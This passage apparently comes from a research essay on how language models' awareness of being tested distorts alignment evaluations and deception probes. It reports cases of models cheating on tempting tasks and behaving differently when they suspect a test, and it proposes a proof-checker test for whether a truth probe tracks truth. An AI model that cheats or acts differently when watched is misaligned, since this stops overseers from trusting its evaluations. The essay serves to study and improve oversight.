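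How the models interpreted the test's purpose may explain this. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because a warning can look like such an instruction. If a researcher labelled every ignored warning as disobedience, some examples would come from a model that was trying to do what its evaluators wanted.

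Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered only one environment. Together with the OpenAI study, it suggests that developers cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave better, or always worse, when they notice a test.

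Staged tests could still help to compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, even though the scores did not accurately predict how often each one would misbehave. Similarly, a deception probe might still give lies higher scores than honest answers after its cutoff no longer separates the two, as the probes in Cooney and colleagues' study did to some extent.

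Developers could try to measure a model's awareness of being tested and allow for it. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools looked for signs of this awareness inside the model, and a judge scored the findings. They connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The measurement is also a reading of the model's internals, so anyone who uses it to correct a deception probe needs some reason to think the measurement is accurate.

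OpenAI warns that an environment one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next. Similarly, when Smith and colleagues asked Google's models how plausible the MASK prompts were, larger and newer models generally found them less plausible. This makes trends across model sizes harder to interpret. If a deception probe does worse on a more capable model, the model may represent deception differently, or it may not have believed the scenario.

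### An illustrative test with a proof checker

For truth, a better test is possible because mathematics has a judge that does not depend on what people believe. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The following test is an illustration, not an experiment that anyone has reported:

1. Reviewers label easy mathematical claims as true or false, including whatever mistakes they naturally make. Researchers fit a truth probe on these labels, and fix its layer and cutoff.
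2. They collect hard claims that nobody has yet settled. The reviewers give their best guess about each claim, and the researchers record the probe's verdict.
3. People or AI systems look for a proof of each claim or of its negation, and the proof checker verifies what they find. The claims that remain unsettled are left out of the scoring.
4. The researchers compare the probe's accuracy with the reviewers'.

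Suppose the reviewers are right about 70% of the hard claims, as in the earlier example, and the researchers want to be able to detect a probe that is right about 80%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding this difference if it exists. The standard formula for two separate groups of claims, one judged by the probe and one by the reviewers, is

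n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With them, the test needs about 290 settled claims in each group. If the probe and the reviewers are scored on the same claims, as in the steps above, the number of claims needed depends on how their mistakes overlap. It is about 80 if the probe corrects some of the reviewers' mistakes and adds no new ones, and about 300 if the two sets of mistakes are unrelated.

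Overall accuracy is not enough, because a grounded signal also has to be right where the supervisor is wrong. Among 290 hard claims, the reviewers would misjudge about 87. These claims separate probes that would otherwise look similar:

| What the probe does | Accuracy on all hard claims | Accuracy on claims the reviewers misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks what a reviewer would accept | 70% | 0% |
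| Follows the reviewers but corrects a third of their mistakes | 80% | 33% |
| Tracks truth, with mistakes unrelated to the reviewers' | 80% | 80% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |

With 87 claims, the standard error on the last column is at most about five percentage points, so the test could easily distinguish 33% from 80%. Both columns matter, because the random guesser does better than the second probe on the reviewers' mistakes, but only because its answers don't depend on the reviewers' judgments, even when those are right.

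A low score could mean either that the probe is tracking the wrong concept or that the model hasn't worked out whether the claims are true. To find out which, the researchers could fit another probe on half of the settled hard claims, using the proof checker's verdicts as labels, and test it on the other half. If that probe did well, the model had the information, and training on the easy labels had produced the wrong direction. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern with their statements about five cities.

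The test still requires some human judgement, because someone has to translate each claim into the formal language, and a mistranslation would give a correct verdict on the wrong claim. But checking a translation is usually much easier than following the proof. The researchers would also need false claims that look as plausible as the true ones, or the probe could succeed by detecting the style of invented claims.

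If the probe scored 80% in both columns, it could not just be reproducing its reviewers' judgments. It also could not be tracking what a better-informed expert would accept, unless that expert happened to be right about claims that nobody had settled. This result would be strong evidence that the probe is grounded on mathematical claims of this kind. It would be weaker evidence for medicine or politics, where the model may represent truth differently, and no evidence about whether the probe would stay accurate if it were used in training.

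A probe that passed would help to detect some lies. If a model asserted a claim that the probe classified as false, the developer would have reason to suspect that the model knew better. The developer still wouldn't know the model's motive. A model might prove a theorem because it wants to help, or because it wants people to trust it with something more important later. It might assert a false theorem to mislead them or by mistake. The proof checker's result for a theorem is the same whatever the model's reason for asserting it.
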